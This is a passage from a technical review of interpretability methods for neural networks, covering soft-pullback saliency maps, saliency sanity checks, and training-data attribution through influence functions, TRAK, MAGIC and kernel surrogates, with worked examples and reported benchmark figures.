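The results depend on the method used for comparison. Compared with noise-averaged gradients, soft pullbacks improved only one of the 12 scores on the two correlation measures and worsened five. On these measures, soft gates seem to offer much the same benefit as averaging over noise. But soft pullbacks were faster, taking 0.1 seconds for ten images on ResNet50, compared with 2.6 seconds for averaging over noisy images.

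Infidelity shows the largest gains:

| Network | Gradient | Soft pullback | Ascent with gradients | Ascent with soft pullbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.3 | 6.0 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VGG11 | 100.1 | 16.3 | 18.5 | 5.6 |
| PVT | 8.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 1.6 |

Soft pullbacks cut infidelity by factors of 5.5, 3.3 and 2.8 in the ascent, and by factors of 14, 6 and 1.4 in the plain maps. On PVT, where the default settings soften nothing, an ascent with ordinary gradients had lower infidelity than the plain soft pullback.

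This measure suits the soft pullback in two ways. First, Satkiewicz and colleagues rescale each map to fit the score changes as well as possible, so a map isn't penalized for being too small in magnitude. Second, replacing a patch is a large change, whereas a gradient describes the effect of very small ones. In the four-path network at (1.1, 1.0), for example, lowering x₁ to 0.5 raises the output from 0.1 to 0.5, but the gradient, which is exact for small changes, predicts a fall of 0.6. The low infidelity is therefore good evidence that soft pullbacks predict the effects of altering patches better than gradients do, but it isn't evidence about small changes.

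The soft pullback maps were also much more stable than the gradient maps on the convolutional networks. On ResNet50, small changes to an image altered the gradient map by up to 95 per cent of its length on average, compared with 12 per cent for the soft pullback. On PVT, both figures were above 100 per cent, and the soft pullback was slightly less stable than the gradient.

Temperature matters more than the early pictures suggested. On ResNet50, infidelity was 6.1 at a temperature of 0.5, which makes the new gate almost identical to the 2025 sigmoid, and 25.5 at a temperature of 0.3. On VGG11, nearly hard gates in the max-pooling layers lowered infidelity from 16.3 to 9.1 but raised maximum sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.56.

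### Saliency sanity checks

Saliency maps have misled researchers before. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that a simple edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. The paper proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. A map that explains what the original network learned should change substantially in both tests.

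Ordinary gradients passed the weight-randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which also modifies the backward pass by setting negative signals to zero at each ReLU unit, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Judging the maps by eye was unreliable. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied gradients by the image, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, even though the signed values had lost almost all correlation with the original map as soon as the top layers were randomised.

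A reader cited this history in the comments on *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable*, Satkiewicz's August 2025 forum post, and asked whether Satkiewicz still thought the method worked. He replied that his theory of the hidden kernel machine supported the method's faithfulness, and that five steps of simple gradient ascent already highlighted the features a person would pick out for each class. The first argument rests on the untested hypothesis. The second relies on the kind of visual evidence that Adebayo and colleagues found unreliable, since what a person would highlight may differ from what the network uses.

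Neither version of the paper reports a test with random weights or shuffled labels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the weights changed the output of every tested method that leaves the backward pass unmodified. This result does not cover soft pullbacks, which modify the backward pass.

There is some reason to expect soft pullbacks to pass the first test. Unlike guided backpropagation, they keep negative signals, so reversing all the output weights of a class reverses its pullback, and random output weights give a different mixture of the hidden units' pullbacks. But someone would still have to run the test, and a pass would prove little by itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. On images with several objects, ordinary gradients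 and guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test.

The one related check in the current paper correlates the map for the right class with the map for a random other class. A lower correlation suggests that a method distinguishes classes better. The average correlation was below 0.07 for soft pullbacks on every network and between 0.12 and 0.21 for the ascent, but the average for soft pullbacks is low because positive and negative correlations cancel. The standard deviations for soft pullbacks are 0.33 to 0.42, so many of the individual correlations must be strongly negative. Ignoring sign, the typical correlation is about 0.3 to 0.4 for soft pullbacks and 0.2 to 0.3 for the ascent, which favors the ascent.

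### The cost of smoothing

Mehrpanah and colleagues treat any smoothed map as the gradient of a surrogate f̃, and define the explanation gap as

∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

In the four-path network, the soft pullback of 2025 contributes 1.39 to this integral at (1.1, 1.0), where the gradient's squared length is 2, but only about 0.00001 at (3, 1). The gap therefore comes almost entirely from inputs near where the gates switch.

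The surrogate is usually unknown, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap as the difference between the average spatial frequencies of the smoothed map and the gradient. Speckled maps have a higher average frequency. They also trained a second network with smoothed ReLU units from the start. The table gives their results, multiplied by 10,000, for a convolutional network trained on ten ImageNet classes.

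| Method | Frequency, ReLU network | Gap | Frequency, smoothed network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy images | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

The ordinary gradient of the smoothed network had a lower frequency than any smoothed map of the ReLU network, and it had no gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore recommend changing the network rather than the explanation. This helps only people who can train their own network, and the smoothed networks learned more slowly. In 2025, Satkiewicz raised the related possibility that training with soft pullbacks in place of gradients might improve both accuracy and interpretability.

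The estimate is crude because reversing the sign of every value in a map leaves its frequencies unchanged, so a map with the wrong sign at every pixel could still have no gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues' link between speckle and sharp changes in the network also draws on kernel theory. They advise treating that theory with caution, although their experiments support it for networks of ordinary width.

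The gap also cannot show that the gradient is the better explanation, because it is measured from the gradient, whose own gap is therefore zero by definition. The gradient, including its speckle, is needed to explain how an almost invisible change to the pixels could flip a prediction, but the infidelity results suggest that a soft pullback may better show what covering the dog's ear would do. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not test soft pullbacks, but their argument that a smoother map describes something other than the network's exact local behaviour applies here too.

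### Selecting paths instead of softening gates

*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the linear form over paths, but it keeps the hard gates. Working back from the output, it selects the active units in each layer that most favour the class in question and adds up only the paths through them. The method doesn't need paths to stay fixed during training, because it selects units afresh for each image and class.

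In one of their examples, a small network computes

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) + 2) − 1

and assigns an input to the positive class if the output is above zero. At (1, 4) all three units are on, the output is 3, and the gradient is (−2, 0), so x₂ appears irrelevant. The unit with input x₁ + x₂ − 4 counts against the positive class. The method leaves it out, which gives the coefficients (−1, 1), so x₂ now appears to support the classification.

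Lim and colleagues consider this more consistent, since the gradient mixes evidence for both classes. But the gradient is accurate for small changes, because the output stays at 3 when x₂ moves slightly up or down. The selected path is a better guide to large reductions, since lowering x₂ to 2 does reduce the output. However, it predicts a fall of 2, and the output falls by only 1, to 2. Leaving out the opposing evidence makes the explanation consistent by design, whether or not the network's evidence was mixed.

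The selection can also separate parts of an image. In a photograph of a fox, different paths highlighted the eyes and an ear. When a network misclassified a mantis as a prison, the paths for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars.

Lim and colleagues tested their maps on VGG-16, a convolutional network, using ten ImageNet classes. They inserted an image's pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the network recognised the image, then deleted pixels in the same order.

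| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected paths | 0.936 | 0.179 |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.928 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 |
| Blurred integrated gradients | 0.924 | 0.168 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.920 | 0.275 |
| Gradient | 0.822 | 0.255 |

The selected paths came first on insertion and third on deletion. Guided GradCAM, a variant of guided backpropagation, came second on insertion, but Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps hardly change when the network's weights are randomized. A high insertion score is therefore weak evidence that a map reflects what the network has learned.

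## Crediting training examples through a linearised network

Data attribution credits training examples, whereas a pixel map credits parts of one image. For a linear model, a short formula gives the effect of removing a training example, and several methods apply this formula to a linearised network.

### Removing an example from a linear model

Suppose we fit the model f(x) = wx to two training examples, with targets of 1 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2. No slope w fits both exactly. Least squares gives w = (1 × 1 + 2 × 3) / (1² + 2²) = 1.4, with errors of 0.4 and −0.2. Removing the second example lowers w by 0.4, to 1.

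To estimate such a change without refitting, give each example j a data weight sⱼ, which is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it is not. The fitted w minimises

½ Σⱼ sⱼ (⟨w, φ(xⱼ)⟩ − yⱼ)²

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so Σⱼ sⱼeⱼφ(xⱼ) = 0, where eⱼ is the error on example j. Differentiating this condition with respect to sᵢ, with all data weights at 1, gives

dw/dsᵢ = −H⁻¹φ(xᵢ)eᵢ

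where H = Σⱼ φ(xⱼ)φ(xⱼ)ᵀ is the Hessian of the loss. Statisticians call this derivative the influence function. Removing example i lowers sᵢ from 1 to 0, so the first-order estimate of the change in w is H⁻¹φ(xᵢ)eᵢ. In the example H is 5, and the estimate for the second point is 2 × (−0.2) / 5 = −0.08, a fifth of the true change.

The estimate is this far off even though the model is exactly linear in its parameter. If the second example has data weight s, the fitted slope is

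w(s) = (1 + 6s) / (1 + 4s)

This curve has a derivative of 0.08 at s = 1 and 2 at s = 0, so a straight line drawn from s = 1 misses most of the drop. A model that is linear in its parameters can still depend nonlinearly on the data weights.

For a linear model, one extra factor makes the estimate exact:

change in w = H⁻¹φ(xᵢ)eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = φ(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹φ(xᵢ)

The number hᵢ is the leverage of example i, which measures how strongly the fit at xᵢ depends on that example's own answer. The second example has a leverage of 0.8, so the factor is 5. The first has a leverage of 0.2, and removing it changes w by 0.1 instead of the estimated 0.08. The first-order estimates are the same size for both examples, but removing the second actually changes w four times as much as removing the first.

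Leverages add up to the number of features if H is invertible. With 10 features and 10,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.001 and the correction hardly matters. But a network often has more parameters than training examples, and its linearised version may fit every example exactly. Every error is then zero, and so is every first-order estimate. The small model with features x and x² fits both of its examples exactly, so the first-order estimate for removing the example at x = 2 is zero, but removing it raised the prediction at x = 3 from 0 to 12.

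### Influence functions and Newton steps

The exact formula is a case of Newton's method, which approximates a loss by a quadratic and moves to the quadratic's minimum. To remove a set of examples, an influence function changes the parameters by H⁻¹Σgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss at the trained parameters and the sum is over the removed examples. A single Newton step uses the same sum but replaces H with the Hessian of the remaining examples. In the two-point model that Hessian is 1 instead of 5, which explains the missing factor of five. With squared loss the quadratic is the loss itself, so one step gives the refitted model exactly.

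Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how large the two errors are when the loss is convex but not quadratic. Their main case is logistic regression, a linear classifier, with n examples and d normally distributed features. If k randomly chosen examples are removed, and both k and d are much smaller than √n, the average error of the Newton step is about

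kd / n²

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The average gap between the Newton step and the influence function is about

√(kd) (k + d) / n²

For a model with 100 features, the influence function is roughly ten times less accurate than the Newton step at estimating the effect of removing a single training example. Influence functions tend to predict the direction of a change correctly but underestimate its size, especially when there are many features.

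Influence functions remain more popular than Newton steps because they are additive. The estimate for a group of examples is the sum of the estimates for its members, so one inverse Hessian is enough for every group, whereas a Newton step requires a new inverse for each. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove their theorems only for convex problems, which excludes deep networks. They consider the convex case important for networks too, because leading attribution methods first replace the network with a convex model.

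### TRAK

One such method is TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built on the empirical NTK at the end of training. It has five steps:

1. **Gradients at the trained parameters.** The output for an example z is f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the right class. TRAK replaces the network with its linearisation around the final parameters θ\*. With cross-entropy loss, training this linearised network is a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients ∇f(zᵢ; θ\*).
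2. **Random projection.** A gradient has one entry per parameter, often millions. Multiplying it by a random matrix shortens it to a list φᵢ of a few thousand numbers. With high probability this nearly preserves inner products, and so the kernel.
3. **The linear-model formula.** The score of training example i for the prediction on z is φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where Φ is the matrix with rows φᵢ. The factor 1 − pᵢ plays the part of the error.
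4. **Averaging over several models.** The same training recipe can produce quite different networks. TRAK trains several on random subsets of the data, averages the factors 1 − pᵢ and the rest of the formula separately, and multiplies the two averages.
5. **Thresholding.** TRAK moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero.

The full Newton formula for logistic regression also divides by one minus the leverage and weights the examples inside the matrix. Park and colleagues dropped both corrections because they made little difference. The leverage correction probably mattered little because of the projection. With 4,000 projected features and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the average leverage is 0.08, so the correction is typically below 10 per cent. Without the projection, the gradients would have far more entries than there are images, and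 the leverages could be close to 1.

TRAK treats the network as linear in its parameters around θ\*. It also adds up the scores of a group of training examples, which treats the output as linear in the data weights. The first assumption is more doubtful, since a network retrained from new random weights can end up far from θ\*. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only as well as the linear approximation does.

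### Testing scores by retraining

Researchers often judge attribution methods by whether the top-scoring examples look relevant, but that does not show that the network relied on them. Park and colleagues proposed a stricter test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They train new networks on each of many random subsets of the training data and record the output for a test example. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test examples. It is 1 if the method ranks the subsets correctly and about 0 if its predictions are unrelated to the actual outputs.

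To evaluate TRAK, Park and colleagues trained five networks on each of 100 random halves of the training data, which partly averaged out the randomness in training. On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.355 with 100 independently trained networks, and 0.329 with 100 saved versions from only five training runs. A correlation of 0.355 accounts for about 13 per cent of the variance in the ranks. Still, this was a clear advance in 2023. The most accurate alternative, datamodels, fits the scores directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained networks, and TRAK came close to its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. On CIFAR-10, the correlation with individual datamodel scores was 0.26 for TRAK, 0.03 for influence functions and zero for TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over training.

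TRAK also did better with gradients from later in training. With 1,000 projected features, the LDS was 0.100 after one epoch, 0.265 after ten and 0.308 after 25. This fits the finding that the kernel improves quickly at first and more slowly afterwards, although the factors 1 − pᵢ also change during training.

### Kernel surrogates and the outputs they match

A different approach is to fit a kernel machine to stand in for the network and read the credit off its terms. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, used the empirical NTK of the trained network. Their main version, the trace NTK, adds up the gradient similarities for all classes and rescales the result so that every input has a similarity of 1 to itself. The surrogate's score for class c is

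Σᵢ W_cᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b_c

where the weights W_cᵢ and the constants b_c come from training on the same labels as the network. The credit of training example i is its term in this sum, plus an equal share of b_c.

They measured fidelity by using Kendall's τ to compare the probabilities that the surrogate and the network gave to the right class. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of test inputs that both models rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

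| Network and task | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy minus network's | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, two classes | 99.6% | +0.03 points | 0.708 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 98.0% | −2.2 points | 0.882 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR, two classes | 94.9% | −2.1 points | 0.711 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | −0.3 points | 0.776 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | −0.4 points | 0.700 |
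| BERT, a language model, on grammatical acceptability | 83.4% | −0.1 points | 0.78 |

A τ of 0.70 means that the models rank about 85 per cent of pairs in the same order. Engel and colleagues describe this as high faithfulness, and it is good evidence that the final kernel captures much of what these networks compute. Accuracy would have been a poor guide to faithfulness, because on ResNet18 an approximation of the kernel that needs less compute gave a surrogate just as accurate as the one in the table, but with a τ of only 0.407. The trace NTK of ResNet18 took 389 hours to compute, while a randomly projected version took 1.1 hours and reached a τ of 0.737.

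However, even when a kernel model matches the network's outputs, neither the terms of its kernel sum nor a kernel computed after training shows the effect of removing a training example. Engel and colleagues did not retrain any network to check their attributions.

Engel and colleagues also found that no small group of training images dominates the credit for a prediction, and they warn that showing only the top few images can mislead. This seems to conflict with TRAK's last step, in which Park and colleagues set small scores to zero because earlier retraining experiments had found that predictions often depend on only a few examples. But the two groups measured different things. If a thousand similar images each supply a thousandth of a kernel sum, removing one may change nothing because the others make up for it. Rescaling the kernel also spreads the credit more evenly, as Engel and colleagues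 point out.

### What influence functions estimate when they miss retraining

By 2022 there was strong evidence that influence functions often fail to predict the results of retraining deep networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that the linear approximation, which was usually blamed, accounted for little of this failure.

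In practice, researchers replace the Hessian of a network with G + λI. The matrix G, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, is the Hessian the loss would have if the network were linearised at its current parameters. The damping term λ makes the matrix invertible. Bae and colleagues split the gap between the resulting estimates and actual retraining into five parts:

- **Warm start.** The estimate describes a change that begins at the trained parameters, whereas retraining begins at the initial ones.
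- **Proximity.** Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- **Non-convergence.** If the original training stopped early, further training also improves the fit to all the other examples, which has nothing to do with the removed one.
- **Linearisation.** The estimate is only a first-order approximation.
- **Solver error.** Computing the inverse of a huge matrix requires further approximations.

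In tests on classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling, the first three parts caused most of the gap. The errors from linearisation and the solver were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

In the model with features x and x², the effect of removing the example at x = 2 depends on where retraining starts. If training continues from the trained weights, nothing changes, because the model already fits the remaining example. The model predicts 12 only if training restarts from zero. The influence estimate of zero is therefore exactly right for continued training but badly wrong for a fresh start.

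Bae and colleagues named the quantity that influence functions do approximate the proximal Bregman response function. It is the parameter list θ that minimises

Σⱼ D(f(xⱼ; θ), f(xⱼ; θ\*)) − L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ\*‖²

For squared error, D is half the squared difference between the new output and the old one. The formula describes a network that does worse on example i while keeping its parameters and its outputs on the training data close to what they were. In the two-point model with λ = 0, the minimum is w = 1, the same as after retraining, but in a deep network the minimum and the retrained solution can differ greatly.

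This target has become standard for large models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it with the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a response to the poor performance of the original version. Linearising a trained network can thus be accurate for small changes around that network, but it may not predict what a new training run would produce.

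### Differentiating through training

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, predict retraining without linearising the network at all. They treat the whole training run as a function that turns data weights into a final output, and they compute the derivative of that function exactly. For gradient descent with learning rate ε, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂sᵢ = −ε Σₜ ⟨∂f/∂θₜ₊₁, ∇Lᵢ(θₜ)⟩

Here Lᵢ is the loss on example i, and ∂f/∂θₜ₊₁ measures how a small change in the parameters after step t affects the final output, including through its effect on later training steps. The path-integral formula instead uses the gradient of the output at step t, so it leaves out the effect on later steps.

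MAGIC computes the derivative by going backwards through training, one step at a time. It then predicts the output for any choice of data with a straight line:

f(s) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ (sᵢ − 1) ∂f/∂sᵢ

where f(1) is the output with every data weight at 1. The only linear approximation is in the data weights.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of 1 per cent of the training data and retraining the network. They kept the initial weights and the order of the data fixed, so that only the missing examples would change the result. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the outputs of the retrained networks, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On a fine-tuned language model, Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas TRAK and an efficient form of influence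 functions were off by orders of magnitude.

The comparison puts TRAK at some disadvantage, because TRAK averages over several networks and so cannot predict effects specific to one training run. The 0.96 is also not comparable with TRAK's earlier 0.355, which came from removing half of the data. But the result shows that an additive score computed without linearising the network can predict the outcome of retraining almost perfectly.

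Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test with ten CIFAR-10 networks. MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent. On a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories, MAGIC scored above 0.99 at both removal levels.

The main drawback is that each prediction requires its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as long as training itself. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can handle a weighted mixture of predictions, and Chen and colleagues used this to estimate the scores for 500 predictions from 100 passes. The LDS with 1 per cent removed fell to 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 for the language model. Another choice of mixtures recovered the full table of CIFAR-10 scores with a relative error of only 16 per cent, but its LDS was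 0.34. The two measures disagree because a few predictions with very large scores dominate the error for the whole table, whereas the LDS weights every prediction equally.

### Two kinds of linearity

MAGIC works on networks that are far from linear because linearity in the parameters and smooth dependence on the data weights are separate properties. The two-point model is linear in its parameters but does not depend very smoothly on the data weights, since its slope follows a steep curve as the second example's weight changes.

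The reverse can happen in the model abx. Suppose a and b start at 0.01 and the model trains on 100 examples at x = 1, of which 99 have the right answer 1 and one has the right answer 2. Training brings the output to the average, 1.01. The kernel again grows about 10,000-fold, and no linearisation around the starting weights describes that growth. But removing the example with answer 2 changes the output by −0.01, and the derivative with respect to that example's data weight gives a close estimate, −0.0099.

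An exact derivative can also be useless. The previous two-parameter model, f(x) = ax₁ + bx₂ + abx₃, learns a from one training example. If that example has data weight s, then after training for time T

a = 2 − exp(−sT)

At T = 0.1, the derivative predicts that removing the example lowers a by 0.090, and the actual drop is 0.095. At T = 10, it predicts a drop of 0.00045, but the actual drop is 1. After long training, halving the example's weight barely changes a, but removing the example changes it greatly, because the model can't learn the same thing from any other example.

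Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. It is often enough to train for a few hundred steps first and attribute only the training after that. Even with smooth training, MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

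Over long training runs, the derivative can also grow until the scores overflow. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In the smaller model, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with every backward step. Over 30,518 steps this compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7 per cent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the derivative kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. With 12 retrained subsets per run, neither value could be distinguished from chance.

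Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. In the larger model, Lee and colleagues attributed 100 steps at each of four stages, and the median LDS was at least 0.99 at three stages and at least 0.86 at the fourth. Inner products of gradients at a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero on the same subsets. This baseline ignores changes in the kernel and anything the optimiser does beyond plain gradient descent, so the experiment does not show which omission mattered more. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) also identifies path length and learning rate as main sources of error in related methods that follow the training path.

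### Interactions between parts of the training data

A linear function of the data weights cannot represent interactions between training examples, such as the one between the two examples in the two-parameter model. If the effects of removing each example separately are added together, the output at (0, 0, 1) should fall from 4 to 0 when both are removed, but it would fall only to 1.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, address this for whole training tasks instead of single examples. They describe a choice of tasks by a list s of zeros and ones, and predict the resulting performance with

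g(s) = Σⱼ cⱼ exp(−γ ‖s − s⁽ʲ⁾‖²)

where the lists s⁽ʲ⁾ are choices of tasks whose results they have already estimated, and the numbers cⱼ and γ come from fitting those results. The squared distance counts the tasks on which two choices differ. This kernel measures the similarity of training sets, while the NTK measures the similarity of inputs.

They also proved that a linear surrogate fitted to such results gives approximately the same scores as influence functions if interactions are weak. On a simple classification problem, both sets of scores correlated at about 0.97 with the true effects of removing examples. When interactions mattered, the kernel surrogate did better. Its residual error was 1.0 on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.4 for the linear surrogate, and 1.5 on arithmetic tasks, compared with 4.6. Across their experiments, the kernel surrogate's correlation with the effects of removing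 single tasks was 25 per cent higher than that of earlier methods.

Fitting g would normally require retraining for many choices of tasks. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by linearising a pretrained network in its parameters, which caused average errors of 0.4 to 2.4 per cent in their tests. Their approach is the opposite of MAGIC's.

| Method | Linear in the network's parameters? | Linear in the data weights? |
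|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with the Gauss–Newton Hessian | yes, around the trained network | yes |
| Newton step on a linearised network | yes, around the trained network | no |
| TRAK | yes, around the trained network | yes |
| MAGIC | no | yes |
| Kernel surrogate for tasks | yes, around a pretrained network | no |

### Which counterfactual

Two methods can disagree and both be accurate if they estimate different influences. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an influence by three choices: the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data, and the training process that follows the change.

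The two-point model shows why the choice of behaviour matters. It predicts 4.2 at x = 3. Removing the first example raises the prediction to 4.5, and removing the second lowers it to 3, so the two examples have opposite effects on the prediction. Now suppose the behaviour of interest is the loss and the right answer is 4. The loss is 0.02 with both examples, 0.125 without the first and 0.5 without the second, so both examples reduce it. These figures are exact.

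Li and colleagues ran a larger version of this comparison on a linear classifier of clothing images, where they could compute the true effects. Ranking the training examples by their effect on the loss gave a very different order from ranking them by their effect on the raw class score. Removing an example and increasing its weight also gave different rankings. The rankings depended on the training process too, as the effects of one gradient step were almost unrelated to those of re-optimising the model.

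One gradient step on example i changes the output at x in proportion to the kernel and to the slope of example i's loss. The resulting change in the behaviour of interest also depends on that behaviour's slope with respect to the output. A score that uses only the kernel leaves out both slopes. It measures how the output at x would change after a standard step that raises the output at xᵢ, whether or not the network had anything left to learn from that example.

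Because training is random, one must also choose whether to explain a single run or the distribution of possible runs. MAGIC describes one run with a fixed seed, and its scores may not apply to the next run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between the old and new rankings of text blocks was at most 0.09. Someone choosing data for a future model would learn little from such a ranking unless they averaged over many runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proposes predicting how the whole distribution of possible trained models would change. It reports that influence functions approximately solve this problem even when the loss is not convex and has many minima. If so, the scores may fail to predict a single retrained network but still describe how retrained networks differ on average.

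### Useful rankings from a poor approximation

Many uses of data attribution only require a good ranking of the training examples. In the two-point model, the first-order estimate for the second example is a fifth of the true value, but the estimates correctly predict which removal raises the slope and which lowers it. The forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out* asks what else influence functions can be used for, given that they fail to predict the result of retraining. Bae and colleagues suggest using them to find mislabelled or unusually influential examples, a task for which the estimated local change is informative enough.

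Engel and colleagues' test with poisoned data supports this view. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images as one target class, so the network learned to assign any image with a square to that class. They then flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of the five most similar training images were poisoned.

| Kernel | τ on clean images | τ on poisoned images | Share of flagged images that were poisoned | Share of poisoned images flagged |
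|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.643 | 0.569 | 99.99% | 100% |
| Trace NTK without rescaling | 0.344 | 0.125 | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| Similarity in the last hidden layer | 0.552 | 0.454 | 1.65% | 50.6% |

Without rescaling, the trace NTK gave a very poor surrogate but found nearly all the poisoned images. The last hidden layer gave a better surrogate but failed to find them. Fidelity to the network's outputs was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for tracing the poison. However, the yellow square is a much clearer signal than most influences in a training set.

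In one of their harder tests, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on short texts and used TRAK to find the ones responsible for facts it had learned. A standard text search was much better than TRAK at finding texts that state the fact. But removing the texts TRAK chose and retraining the model lowered its accuracy on those facts by 34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the texts the search chose and 12 per cent for those the benchmark lists as stating the facts. The model may have combined several texts, or learned from sentences of a similar form. In another test, they trained a model to match images with captions. Removing the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores, less than half a per cent of the data, lowered the similarity between a target image and its caption by 0.36. Removing the 400 pairs most similar to the target lowered it by 0.11.

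Scores can also be informative about groups of examples when they are unreliable for individual ones. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, worked examples and simple number facts appeared among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks at 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the data, and this pattern recurred across runs. The larger model solved none of 200 test problems when all the worked examples were removed, compared with 148 when the same amount of random data was removed. Ranking the four kinds of arithmetic data by score gave the same order as ranking them by the damage from removing them, although two rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24.

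In all these cases, it took a separate experiment to show that the ranking was useful. A high score would not have been enough, especially since tiny changes to training images can turn a helpful example into a harmful one, as happened in networks with linearised attention.

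## Reading learned features from the kernel's eigenvectors

Some researchers use a network's kernel to list the features the network has learned. According to the empirical NTK hypothesis, kernel regression with the end-of-training kernel reproduces the network. If this holds and a few of the kernel's eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the leading eigenvectors are natural candidates for the features the network uses.

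### Patterns over a data set

Take four inputs: the words "dog", "dogs", "cat" and "cats". Suppose a kernel gives each word a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.6 to the other word with the same number (singular or plural), 0.2 to the other word for the same animal, and 0 to the remaining word. The kernel matrix then has these eigenvectors:

| Pattern | dog | dogs | cat | cats | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
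| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Singular or plural | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Dog or cat | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Remainder | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Each eigenvector has one entry per input, so it is a pattern over the data set. Most other methods for finding features look for a direction in a layer, meaning a combination of hidden units. A new input's score on an eigenvector is the sum of its similarities to the inputs in the data set, each multiplied by that input's entry in the eigenvector.

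A large eigenvalue does not show that a model uses the pattern. With eigenvectors vⱼ of length one and eigenvalues λⱼ, kernel regression predicts

k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y = Σⱼ (⟨vⱼ, y⟩ / λⱼ) ⟨k(x), vⱼ⟩

If the task is to tell dogs from cats, the right answers are (1, 1, −1, −1). The singular–plural pattern has the larger eigenvalue, but its inner product with these answers is zero, so it contributes nothing. Reading features from the kernel is easier to justify at the end of training, because training tends to strengthen the kernel along the target, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found.

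Individual eigenvectors can also be arbitrary when several eigenvalues are equal or nearly equal, and then only the space those eigenvectors span is meaningful. If a shared number and a shared animal both gave a similarity of 0.4, both patterns would have an eigenvalue of 1, and any mixture of them would be an eigenvector too. One mixture is (1, 0, 0, −1), which contrasts "dog" with "cats" and ignores the other two words.

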